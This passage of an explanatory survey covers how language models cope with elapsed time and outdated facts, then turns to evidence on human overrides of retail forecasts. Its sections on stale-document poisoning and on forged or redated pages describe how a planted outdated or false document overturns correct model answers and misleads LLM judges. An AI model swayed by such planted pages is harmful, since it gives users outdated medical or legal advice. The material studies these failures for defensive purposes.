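The researchers tested 18 models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and models from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families. Without timestamps on the messages, the models had almost no way to tell how much time had passed, and the best score was just above 55%. With timestamps, no model scored above 65%. When the researchers also stated how much time had passed, most models did no better and the rest gained at most four percentage points, so bad arithmetic was not the main cause of the low scores.

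Timestamps made most models look things up more often, even when people thought it unnecessary. Models also repeated lookups more often in longer conversations, even when similar amounts of time had passed, so they may treat the number of messages as a sign that their information is old. If so, a nurse who asks ten quick questions about the ward could trigger a pointless lookup, while one who comes back three days later with a single question might get the old bed count.

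The Qwen3 models seldom mentioned time in their written reasoning. Fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts contained a timestamp, and at most 16% contained any word about time. Sometimes the reasoning was sound but the model didn't follow it. For example, the small Qwen3-1.7B concluded that it should answer directly and then used a tool anyway in 25% of cases.

A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini substantially, but did little for most other models. The researchers had far more success training five small models on pairs of responses from 50 of the settings, where people preferred one response in each pair to the other. Scores then rose sharply on the other 26 settings, so the models hadn't just memorised the right choice for each setting.

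The human judgments are an imperfect standard. People saw all three versions of a conversation together, which drew their attention to the time gap, while the models saw one at a time. The researchers also discarded surveys in which a person repeatedly wanted a lookup after a short gap but not after a longer one. Both choices probably made the human answers more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. All the models are more than a year old, so the 65% ceiling may no longer hold.

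The score also treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Looking up a bed count again costs a moment, while an old count could send four patients to a full ward. Suppose that changes come at random, with an average of T between them. The chance that a figure is out of date after a time t is then

1 − e^(−t/T)

Looking up a figure again is worthwhile once the chance that it has changed since the last lookup, multiplied by the harm from using an outdated figure, exceeds the burden of another lookup. If the harm is 50 times the burden, the threshold is a 2% chance. A bed count that changes every two hours on average reaches this threshold after about two and a half minutes, while a treatment protocol that changes every two years on average reaches it after about two weeks.

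An operator could program this rule outside the model, so that the model would not have to judge the gap itself. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) also recommend ordinary code for simple checks, such as whether stored data has expired. They tested whether a language model can learn to combine elapsed time with a description of the task. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, problems about expiring data, unfinished jobs, deadlines and idle sessions, and asked it to choose the right action from a list.

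After light training with timestamps in the prompt, the model was right 98.9% of the time. The researchers also tried feeding the elapsed time directly into the network as a number, without showing it in the text. Accuracy was then 93.1%, but it fell to 55.1% when they withheld the time and to 33.2% when they shuffled the times between problems. The model therefore used the number even when it was wrong, so a faulty clock would lead it to the wrong action.

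These scores are much higher than those on TicToc, but the tasks are easier. The ChronoState problems specify how long something stays valid, so each has one correct answer. In TicToc, the model has to infer that a bed count goes out of date faster than a baggage rule. When the researchers trained the direct-input version without problems about usage limits, it got only 51% of those problems right.

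## What happens when facts have changed since a language model was trained?

A language model often gives the old answer, in the same confident tone as a correct one. Suppose a national guideline recommended drug A for sepsis from 2015 to 2024 and has recommended drug B since. A training collection gathered in mid-2025 might contain 900 pages that name drug A and 20 that name drug B. A model that learned only these frequencies would answer "drug A" with about 98% confidence. The old pages were correct when written, and nobody has marked them as outdated. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, a 2021 paper, points out that standard language models can't distinguish new training text from old.

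A model can also learn both the outdated answer and the current one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a company's new chief executive or a team's new coach, in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*. When the question gave no date, four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters rated the former holder more likely than the successor in 53% to 54% of cases. Starting the question with a phrase such as "As of 2023" sometimes reversed the order, so in those cases the model had learned the newer name too.

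Such conflicts made up 10% of the cases in which Llama-3.1-8B could readily produce the newer name, or about 7% of all cases. In the other cases where the old name came first, the model had hardly learned the newer one or the date made no difference. Putting a date in the prompt fixed 61% to 81% of the conflicts, but the researchers counted a case as a conflict only if a date could bring out the newer name, so this result is weak evidence about outdated answers in general. Hossain and colleagues suggest that models produce older facts because those facts appear more often in training, but they tested this only indirectly.

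A model's uncertainty is a poor guide to whether a fact has expired. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, asked six models about heads of government, coaches, chairs and company owners. Llama-2 named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, when the coach was Luis Enrique. Standard measures of uncertainty and correctness separated changed facts from unchanged ones with an AUC of 0.49 to 0.57, hardly better than guessing. A system that searches only when the model seems unsure would therefore skip many of the searches it needs.

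A simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity did much better, with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.95. It may be picking up signs that a fact is of a kind that changes often, or that its last known change was long ago. It can't be detecting the change itself, because that happened after the model was trained. Using the classifier requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give.

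### Revised medical guidelines

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions about medical advice that has changed. The researchers built it by comparing successive guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic. Each question offers the current advice, the outdated advice, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". The last column of the table includes only replies that chose the current or outdated advice.

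| Model | Current advice | Outdated advice | "I don't know" | Current, of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.5% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 0% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 36.7% | 86% |
| MedGemma-4B | 60.1% | 25.0% | 0.1% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 5.6% | 68% |

GPT-4o scored low mostly because it declined to answer. When it did choose between old and new advice, it was right about as often as GPT-5. A doctor might well prefer GPT-4o, since it gave outdated advice half as often as GPT-5.

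Accuracy fell gradually with the year of the current guideline, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because newer advice is rarer in training text. The format probably matters too, since guidelines usually follow trials published years earlier, and a model may work out the right option for a guideline it never saw. Accuracy did drop sharply on the news questions described in the previous section, which asked about events no one could have predicted.

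The models were much worse at recalling what older guidelines had recommended. When the researchers changed the year in each question to that of the earlier guideline, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current advice. GPT-4.1's accuracy, for instance, fell from 78% to 27%. This matters to anyone reviewing an old case, because a treatment given in 2018 has to be judged by the advice of 2018.

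In another test, the models had to say for every year from 2000 to 2026 whether a guideline supported the old advice and whether it supported the new. GPT-5 switched from the old advice to the new at the right time in 3.6% of cases, and 78% of its answer patterns were inconsistent. But the test is strict, because each case needs 54 yes-or-no answers. If one wrong answer spoils the pattern, a model that gets 98% of answers right would pass only about a third of the cases.

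Search gave limited and uneven help. The researchers gave GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 two sets of tools for searching the medical literature, ToolUniverse and Biomni. The effect on scores ranged from a loss of 3.2 points, for GPT-5 with Biomni on current advice, to a gain of 14.1 points, for GPT-5 with ToolUniverse on historical advice. GPT-5 without tools scored 79.7% in this comparison but 70.7% in the main one. This unexplained nine-point difference is larger than every change except the 14.1-point gain, so the smaller effects are doubtful.

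In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the system found the right guideline, but a web search also brought in other pages, and the model gave the wrong answer.

### Where a search goes wrong

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, examined this kind of failure with a set of tests called TREK. One of their examples concerns the record for the most Album of the Year awards. A search-augmented model can go wrong at three stages:

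- Query: the model adds "2023" to its search terms and gets the facts for the wrong year.
- Retrieval: the search engine ranks old pages first. These report that the sound engineers Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea are tied with four wins, which stopped being true in February 2024.
- Reasoning: the model has the right page but follows another one, such as a 2026 page naming Taylor Swift, who holds the record among performing artists only. It may also misread the right page.

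To find which stage failed, the researchers first check whether the search results contained the necessary evidence. If not, they use another language model to judge whether the search queries were reasonable. They then ask the question again with only the right evidence. If the model still fails, it can't interpret that evidence. If it succeeds but fails when the researchers add the other pages back, those pages distracted it. One wrong answer can involve failures at several stages.

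The main test used 144 questions about fast-changing facts from three existing collections. The table gives accuracy with the models' high reasoning settings.

| Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 17.4% |

The gain depends on the search tool. GPT-5.4 reached 70.1% with OpenAI's own search, 41.0% with Tavily, a commercial alternative, and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. The latter two scores are below its score from memory, so poor search results made the model abandon correct answers it would have given without search.

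For the two best systems, most failures involved reasoning after retrieval. The published percentages correspond to 18 reviewed failures for GPT-5.4, of which 16 involved reasoning and 5 involved the query or retrieval. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, all 26 involved reasoning and 6 also involved the query or retrieval. The samples are small, but the difference between the stages is too large to be chance. Conflicting pages were the main cause, though misreading became more common on the hardest questions.

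Some of the answer keys were also out of date. Hu and colleagues found that 76% of the errors in the keys came from answers that had changed since the keys were written, and another 10% from source pages that no longer supported the answer. They kept the faulty keys when scoring, so a model could lose marks for giving a current answer. Of the 43 GPT-5.4 answers marked wrong, the review attributed 18 to the model itself. If the other 25 were all correct, its true accuracy would be 87.5%. AI companies have since released stronger models, so the scores probably understate what the best current systems can do.

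### Why "take the newest document" fails

Always trusting the newest page would resolve many of these conflicts, and it would have scored well on earlier tests because nearly all of their misleading documents were older than the right one. Hu and colleagues therefore built a version with other kinds of misleading documents. Some are real pages, often newer, that answer a slightly different question, like the one about Taylor Swift. Others are outdated pages with a new publication date, or copies of the right page with a false name or number inserted.

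| Documents given to the model | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the right evidence | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| With outdated and off-target pages | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| With republished and false pages too | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

Outdated pages alone did limited damage to accuracy, which is consistent with models simply checking the dates. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated pages, without changing the text, lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. Swapping the web addresses of correct and false pages lowered it by 23.6 points. The models relied heavily on dates and web addresses, which anyone who republishes a page can change.

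When some pages were false and the addresses were visible, asking GPT-5.4-mini to check each page for relevance and reliability before answering raised its accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6%. It didn't help when all the pages were genuine. With the addresses hidden, it may be impossible to identify the right answer to some questions, since a careful forgery can look just like the original. Two people checked 30 questions and found none that were impossible, but they didn't check most of the set.

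The newest document is also the wrong choice when a question is about the past, or when that document changes only part of an older one.

### When the search finds only an outdated document

In the TREK tests, the documents included the right evidence. An outdated document can do more harm when it is the only one. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for forty years. The researchers took the questions a model answered correctly from memory, added one outdated document, and counted how many answers became wrong.

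With a neutral prompt on medical questions, the document overturned 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's. These figures rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt instructed the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge. Across four models, this stronger instruction overturned 66% to 91% of correct medical answers but only 17% to 35% of correct software answers. GPT-5.5 changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

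The higher figures are partly due to the prompt in the main test, which told models to follow the document and falsely labelled it "most current". With the neutral prompt, which is closer to an ordinary search, about a third of the answers still changed. Current documents corrected 97% to 100% of the models' wrong medical answers. The models therefore used documents readily, whether or not the advice still applied.

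Ahmed and colleagues tested whether telling a model the date helps. They showed models the same old document twice, once with a date when its advice still applied and once with a later date. The correct answer was the old advice for the earlier date and the new advice for the later one.

| Model | Correct switches, dates only | Correct switches, end of validity stated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
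| Llama-3.1-70B | 7 of 50 | 47 or 50 of 50 |

Llama has two results, one for a sentence and one for a small table. The improvement makes sense because dates alone don't show when the advice lapsed. A 2019 guideline may still apply in 2026, or its authors may have withdrawn it in 2020. Once the prompt states the end date, the model only has to compare two dates. Smaller models improved much less, even with the end date.

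A hospital could store each protocol with the dates it took effect and lapsed. Publication dates help less. Ranking search results partly by date reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were right, but could increase it when they were wrong.

### Can a model check whether a document is still current?

Some systems use a second language model, called a judge, to check an answer before the user sees it. The judge may receive a record of which documents have replaced which. Such records are often incomplete, and *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tests how these gaps affect judges.

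The researchers used internet technical standards, whose publisher keeps a reliable list of replacements. For each of 48 replaced standards, they wrote an answer that wrongly cited the old one. Each judge saw the titles, dates and summaries of both the old and the new standard, without any sentence mentioning the replacement. With a correct record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of these 24 errors each judge caught.

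| Judge | No record | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Marked as unverified | With a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than with none. They usually approved the answer without mentioning any conflict between the record and the texts. The wording "no replacement recorded" was true but hardly helped. When Shah and colleagues gave the judges a way to report a conflict, Gemini reported one for 14 of the 24 errors and the others for at most three.

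With the warning, three of the judges regained most of the correct detections they had lost, but their false alarms also returned. Without a record, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. With the record it flagged none, and with the warning it again flagged 8. Every wrongly flagged standard had almost the same title as the newer document, so the judges seem to treat similar titles as a sign of replacement.

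GPT-5.5 caught 96% of all errors when it had only the texts. With the record, it caught every error the record covered and 9 of the 24 errors missing from the record. If those rates hold for other records, GPT-5.5 misses more errors with a record that lacks more than about 7% of replacements than with no record at all. Such a record still prevents the false alarms.

An operator could also separate the two checks, with ordinary code looking up the record and the judge reading only the texts. With Gemma as the judge, this would have caught 37 of the 48 errors, compared with 29 when Gemma received the record and a warning. It would also have raised 6 false alarms on updated standards instead of 1.

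### Training the model on newer text

Developers can also update the model itself instead of relying on search. In continued pretraining, they resume a finished model's pretraining on text from after its cutoff. This costs far less than training a new model, but learning new facts can damage older knowledge stored in the same parameters. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe.

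In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), Öncel, Ali and colleagues updated six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on educational web pages from after the models' cutoffs, then tested them on questions drawn from daily news. The table covers true-or-false questions about events after the original cutoff. "Gained" is the share of questions where the model's answer changed from wrong to right, and "lost" is the share where it changed from right to wrong.

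| Model | Gained | Lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 25.3% | 13.1% | +12.2 points |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20.6% | 15.6% | +5.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.1% | 13.2% | +4.9 |
| OLMo2-1B | 21.5% | 16.7% | +4.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 14.2% | +1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.7% | 11.8% | −1.1 |

Across all their training runs and question types, the researchers estimate that a model lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one it gained. They interpret this as new knowledge replacing old, but some of the losses and gains may be due to chance. If a model guesses on 60% of true-or-false questions before and after the update, 15% of all answers will change from wrong to right and 15% from right to wrong, without any learning or forgetting.

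The gains also don't come only from learning about the events. Five of the six models improved even on questions from pages published after the new training data ended. Their average score on those questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.028, compared with 0.043 on the main set of questions after the cutoff. The models may have learned recent background that helps with later news, or become better at this kind of question in general. Öncel and colleagues also report the best of several training settings for each model, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than an operator should expect.

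Training on the new data hardly reduced the models' general abilities. Each model's average score on 13 standard tests stayed within 0.01 of the original, and most models also improved on news from before the cutoff. One reason is that 60% to 70% of the web addresses in the new data had appeared in earlier collections, so the training also repeated much of the old material.

Data without this overlap causes more forgetting. In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) trained models on Wikipedia and code from separate periods, and scheduled old examples for review with an algorithm designed for people studying with flashcards. The reviews recovered 5 to 37 percentage points of accuracy on old knowledge that plain continued training had lost. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes a simpler method, which mixes in a small amount of the original training data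 and raises the learning rate again at the start of the new training. This kept forgetting close to negligible in models with up to 10 billion parameters.

Öncel and colleagues recommend short, repeated updates on carefully selected text, because most of the improvement came in the first third of training. A set of 6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) worked about as well as a less selective set of 40 billion. Developers can also use a technique called LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model's parameters. LoRA performed about as well as updating the whole model and needed less memory, and developers can remove the add-on if the update goes wrong.

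Continued training doesn't delete the old facts. A model updated in 2026 was still trained on the 900 pages about drug A, and a few new pages about drug B may not outweigh them. The 2021 paper on time-aware models proposed labelling training text with its date. Models trained this way could learn new facts in a thirtieth of the steps needed to retrain from scratch, with similar accuracy and no loss of older knowledge.

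### Editing single facts

Knowledge editing aims to change one fact in a model without retraining it. Researchers write a fact as three parts, for example (sepsis guideline, recommended drug, drug A), and try to replace the last part with "drug B". *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study, describes several approaches. One finds the parameters that seem to hold the fact and changes them directly. Another trains a second network to work out the change. A third adds new parameters to hold the edits, and a fourth stores the edits in a memory outside the model, which makes it similar to search.

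A good edit makes the model give the updated fact when asked about it and leaves unrelated answers unchanged. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) calls these two goals efficacy and specificity. Meeting both goals gets harder as edits accumulate, because each edit changes a model that earlier edits have already altered.

The decline can begin within a few dozen edits. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) introduces an editor called RoSE and tests it on up to 40 successive edits. On Llama-3.1-8B, its overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40. On Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 64.9% after 40 edits, still ahead of the other methods. By comparison, TempoMed-Bench alone contains 721 changes in medical advice.

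For larger numbers of changes, *WikiBigEdit* (2025) found that search worked far better than specialised editing methods, but required more computation for each answer. Further training with LoRA also beat the editing methods, without adding computation per answer. These results are more than a year old, and newer editing methods may do better.

Editing also doesn't record when a fact changed. After an edit replaces drug A with drug B, a doctor who asks what the guideline recommended in 2018 may get drug B. With search, the hospital can keep both protocols and state the dates between which each one applied.

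## Do human corrections improve automated predictions?

Retraining, search and model editing can respond to a change only after it appears in data or documents, but a person may know about it sooner. The manager of the invented hospital knows on the day home monitoring starts that fewer breathless patients will need beds, while a model needs several days of outcomes to detect the change. The manager could lower the bed forecast by hand. This is an override, a person's change to a model's prediction or to an input of the system that uses it.

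Most of the field evidence on human overrides comes from retail, where companies can compare forecasts with sales every day. On average, people improve about as many forecasts as they worsen. But overrides have raised profits in some settings, especially where people had information that the model lacked.

### What people know and how they go wrong

A shop manager who has seen a notice of a road closure can adjust a sales forecast for it, which a model can't do if the closure is missing from its data. Planners may also hear that a competitor has run out of stock, that the marketing department has added a promotion, or that a school holiday has moved. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) describes forecasters at a consumer goods company who could ask colleagues about new displays, other large customers' needs and production changes.

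People also make systematic mistakes, and optimism is one of the best documented. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) found in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* that planners who raised a forecast moved it in the wrong direction more often than planners who lowered one.

Another mistake is reacting to noise. Suppose a shop sells an average of 100 loaves a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and nothing is changing. Yesterday it sold 115, so a planner raises today's forecast to 115. Always forecasting yesterday's sales would give a typical error of 14 loaves, compared with 10 for always forecasting 100. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues add in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting* that people tend to stay too close to their starting figure and to flatten long-term trends.

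People can also count the same thing twice. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 units a week and a discount adds 50. A model that includes the discount as an input forecasts 150. A planner who thinks the forecast leaves out the discount adds another 50 and orders 200.

Experiments with promotions have found that people sometimes adjust forecasts too little and sometimes too much. In *Use and misuse of information* (2016), people received a baseline forecast, the average increase from past promotions and other details about the products. The details distracted them from the average, and they underestimated how much the promotion would add. In *Use of contextual and model-based information in adjusting promotional forecasts*, some people received a forecast that already included the promotion. They tended to misinterpret the information about it and adjusted too much, which made the forecasts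 less accurate.

### Grocery forecasts and the pooled evidence

*Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) studied 30 million AI forecasts for a large European retailer, each predicting one product's sales in one store on one day in 2019. Planners changed about 5% of the forecasts, and only half of their changes were improvements, according to KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from the university of two of the researchers. On average, the changes did not make the forecasts more accurate.

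Large increases to the system's predictions were common but often inaccurate, while large cuts were rarer and generally more accurate. Planners also tended to overcompensate for weather and discounts that the predictions already accounted for. When planners had information the system lacked, such as a local event or a competitor's plans, the chance that a correction improved the prediction could rise above 70%.

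Cuts to a forecast may look more accurate than they are because shops record sales, not demand. Suppose a planner cuts a forecast from 100 units to 60 and the shop stocks only 60. Even if customers wanted 100, the shop would record 60 sales, and the lower forecast would look exactly right. Researchers therefore have to allow for days when a product sold out.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) found a similar pattern in about 147,000 forecasts pooled from six studies. Human changes typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Increases were more likely to reduce accuracy, while cuts, particularly large ones, usually improved it. The paper found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. Instead, they seemed to respond to irrelevant or not very informative details.

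### How often a correction has to be right

Improving half of the forecasts isn't enough if the bad changes do more damage than the good ones repair. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, derive the condition for a benefit. Let ε be the model's error and η the person's change to the forecast. The variance of the new error is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

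The second term is the noise that people add by changing forecasts at all. The third is negative if they tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise forecasts that are too low. Leaving aside any constant bias, the changes improve accuracy only if

cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η)

Suppose a model's forecasts are 10 units too high half the time and 10 too low the other half, and a planner always adjusts them by 10. Adjusting in the right direction removes the error, but adjusting in the wrong direction doubles it to 20, which quadruples the squared error. The planner therefore has to choose the right direction more than 75% of the time to reduce the average squared error. If the planner adjusts by only 5, the break-even point falls to 62.5%.

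The break-even point also depends on how analysts measure error. If they average the errors without squaring them, it is 50% for both sizes of change. A planner who is right 60% of the time and always moves forecasts by 10 therefore improves the average error but worsens the average squared error.

Kesavan and colleagues applied the condition to an experiment at a spare-parts chain. The merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance of the errors but removed 4,130 by offsetting the model's mistakes. The merchants must have known something useful about demand, because correcting a constant bias would not have reduced the variance.

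### Two experiments with spare parts

In that experiment, merchants could change the sales forecasts that an inventory algorithm used as inputs. Kesavan and colleagues report that allowing these changes raised profit by an average of 4.92% compared with leaving the system alone.

An earlier experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha, described in George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), had the opposite result. An American car-parts retailer used an AI tool to flag underperforming products for removal from particular stores. Its buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' decisions in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. The stores where it followed their decisions were 5.77% less profitable.

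| | 2020 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What people could change | The decision to remove a product | The sales forecast behind a stocking decision |
| Average effect on profit | −5.77% | +4.92% |
| New products | Gain of more than 23% | Large gain |
| Older products | Loss | Gain if high-margin, no clear effect if low-margin |

In both experiments, people did best with new products, which have little sales history for a model to learn from. Buyers at an independent car-parts retailer can also ask suppliers which parts sell well. Suppliers learn this before the retailer does because, while a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer.

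In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), the tool did better than the merchants on mature and declining products. These made up most of the range, which explains the overall loss.

The two experiments may well disagree because they let people change different things. A buyer who rejected a removal overruled the tool's final decision and kept the part on the shelf, while a merchant who changed a forecast supplied information about demand and the algorithm still worked out the stock. Product age doesn't explain the disagreement, because only 521 of the 17,476 products in the 2025 experiment were new, and the figures in its appendix imply that older products produced about 70% of the total gain.

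This is an inference, because neither experiment directly compared the two kinds of override. It is consistent with *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* (Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen, 2023), which found that the benefit of human judgment depends on how a company combines it with the model.

The gains in the 2025 experiment varied widely across products. Kesavan and colleagues sorted the products into ten equal groups by the gross margin each earned the previous year. The merchants' changes raised profit in the top three groups and lowered it in three of the bottom four, although the evidence for one of those declines is weak. The other four groups showed no clear effect.

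The top two groups accounted for 97% of the net gain. The chain knew the previous year's margins in advance, so it could have asked merchants to review only a fifth of the range and kept nearly all the benefit. The merchants instead changed the forecasts for about four in five established products, whether the margin was high or low.

### Why accuracy and profit can disagree

Suppose customers want ten units of a car part. Each sale earns the shop $50, and each unsold part costs $5 to store. A forecast of nine loses one sale, which costs $50. A forecast of 13 leaves three parts unsold, which costs $15, so it is less accurate but more profitable. For fresh fish that earns $2 a portion and costs $5 for each portion thrown away, the same forecasts would cost $2 and $15. Whether a planner's optimism raises profit therefore depends on how the cost of a lost sale compares with the cost of an unsold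 item.

The 2025 experiment measured both prediction error and profit. For established products, the average squared error was almost the same with the merchants' changes (2.25) as without them (2.26), although these products produced most of the extra profit. Errors seem to have fallen for high-margin products and may have risen for low-margin ones. The average counts both groups equally, but the high-margin group matters far more to profit.

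The extra profit was also greater for products from large suppliers than for those from small ones, although accuracy changed by about the same amount for both. A retailer that judged its merchants only by forecast accuracy would have missed much of what they contributed.

The grocery study and the pooled analysis measured accuracy. Their results are good evidence that many adjustments don't improve forecasts, but they don't show how much money the planners made or lost for their companies.

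### New products with the opposite result

Revilla and colleagues found that people did worst with new products, meaning those on sale for less than six months. They studied a company that forecasts demand from one of China's largest online retailers. The researchers randomly assigned each of 1,888 products to one of three procedures, which the company used for 50 weeks. The model forecast demand for 873 products without human intervention. Forecasters could intervene in the two main steps of the process for 746 others, and in all six steps for the remaining 269. The table gives the average error as a percentage of actual demand.

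| Products and forecast range | Model alone | People at two steps | People at all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, 2 weeks ahead | 81% | 100% | 199% |
| New, 13 weeks ahead | 105% | 92% | 223% |
| Established, 2 weeks ahead | 50% | 31% | 55% |
| Established, 13 weeks ahead | 159% | 135% | 78% |

Human involvement at every step more than doubled the error for new products. For established products, it halved the error in forecasts 13 weeks ahead, but a lighter review worked best for forecasts two weeks ahead. Revilla and colleagues suggest that people read too much into short-term noise but can use their knowledge of a product's life cycle when forecasting further ahead.

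The paper describes the 13-week measure ambiguously. The measure could be the forecast divided by actual demand, in which case 100% would be perfect. If so, full human involvement would still have helped with established products and hurt with new ones.

These results probably conflict with the spare-parts experiments because the two groups had different information. Car-parts buyers could learn about new products from suppliers who had already seen them sell. The consumer goods forecasters may have had no comparable source, and their model already received the online retailer's own demand figures.

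The evidence about new products is also limited. About 27% of the products were new, so only around 70 new products probably had human involvement at every step. The researchers analysed only the final week's results, from April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. People and models may perform differently in a normal year.

### When managers cut an algorithm's prices

Managers at the online fashion retailer Zalando can override an algorithm that sets a discount for each product and country every week. They can offer a larger discount but not a smaller one, and they choose the same discount for every country. Managers follow fashion trends that are hard to put into data, but a single discount doesn't account for differences between markets.

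*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens et al., 2024) reports two experiments on these overrides. In the first, the researchers ranked the managers' proposed discounts by comparing the expected profit margin with the margin at the algorithm's price. They took the worse half, which covered 32,897 products in 12 countries, and blocked a random selection of these discounts for 15 days. Blocking raised prices by 30%, reduced sales by 65% and raised profit by 237%. The profit increase was so large partly because some of the discounted products were selling at a loss.

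The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days. This time the researchers blocked every override in the randomly chosen group. Among the products that managers had wanted to discount, blocking reduced sales by 39% but had no significant effect on profit. Blocking the higher-ranked half of the overrides did reduce profit, so those overrides were worth keeping.

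Two weeks is a short time to judge a discount. A coat that doesn't sell in January may need a much larger discount in March, but an experiment that ends in January counts only the profit on coats sold by then. Blocking discounts could therefore look more profitable than it is over a full season.

### How people react to a model's mistakes

Human correction is most useful if people intervene more when a model gets worse. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) studies this using two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that replaced a traditional forecasting model with an AI system.

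Planners made larger changes when forecasts had been poor and smaller ones as the system improved. They reacted more strongly to poor performance when the forecasts came from AI. McKinley and colleagues suggest that people expect more of AI and are more disappointed when it fails. At the retailer, planners also made larger changes to AI forecasts in general, but in the laboratory the AI label made no significant difference on its own.

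The retailer changed systems without random assignment, so other changes at the time may explain part of the difference. The study also measures the size of the adjustments, and a large adjustment may be correct after a sudden change in demand.

It is easier to notice that a model has been wrong lately than to spot which prediction is wrong now. In an experiment reported in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), people were less likely to intervene when an algorithm's recommendation was among the least accurate. Being able to monitor and adjust the recommendations made people more willing to use the algorithm, by 7 percentage points, but made their decisions less accurate. Human review that a company adds to reassure its staff may therefore not catch errors.

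### Promotions, holidays and seasons

Promotions are the best-studied of these three. The experiments and the grocery data suggest that people can improve predictions when the model leaves out a promotion, but tend to overcorrect when the model already includes it. The planner therefore needs to know what the model takes into account. For this reason, KLU recommends more exchange between retailers and the companies that supply their AI systems.

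There is much less evidence on holidays. Khosrowabadi and colleagues had data on holidays, but they single out price, freshness and discounts. The same reasoning should still apply. If a school holiday moves by a week and the model has only last year's dates, a planner can correct the forecast. If the model already has the new dates, the same correction counts the holiday twice.

We can learn little from these field experiments about whether people handle seasons well. The 2020 spare-parts experiment lasted a full year, but it mainly compared products at different stages of life, not different times of year. Revilla and colleagues used only one week of results from their 50-week experiment, and the Zalando experiments were too short to include a change of season. A planner who remembers ten winters may handle seasons better than a model trained on two years of data, but none of these studies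 tested that.

### Would a model that adapts do as well?

Many earlier studies compared human judgment with relatively simple, fixed models, as Fildes and colleagues point out in their introduction to the special issue. People can beat a fixed model by correcting errors that retraining would also have removed.

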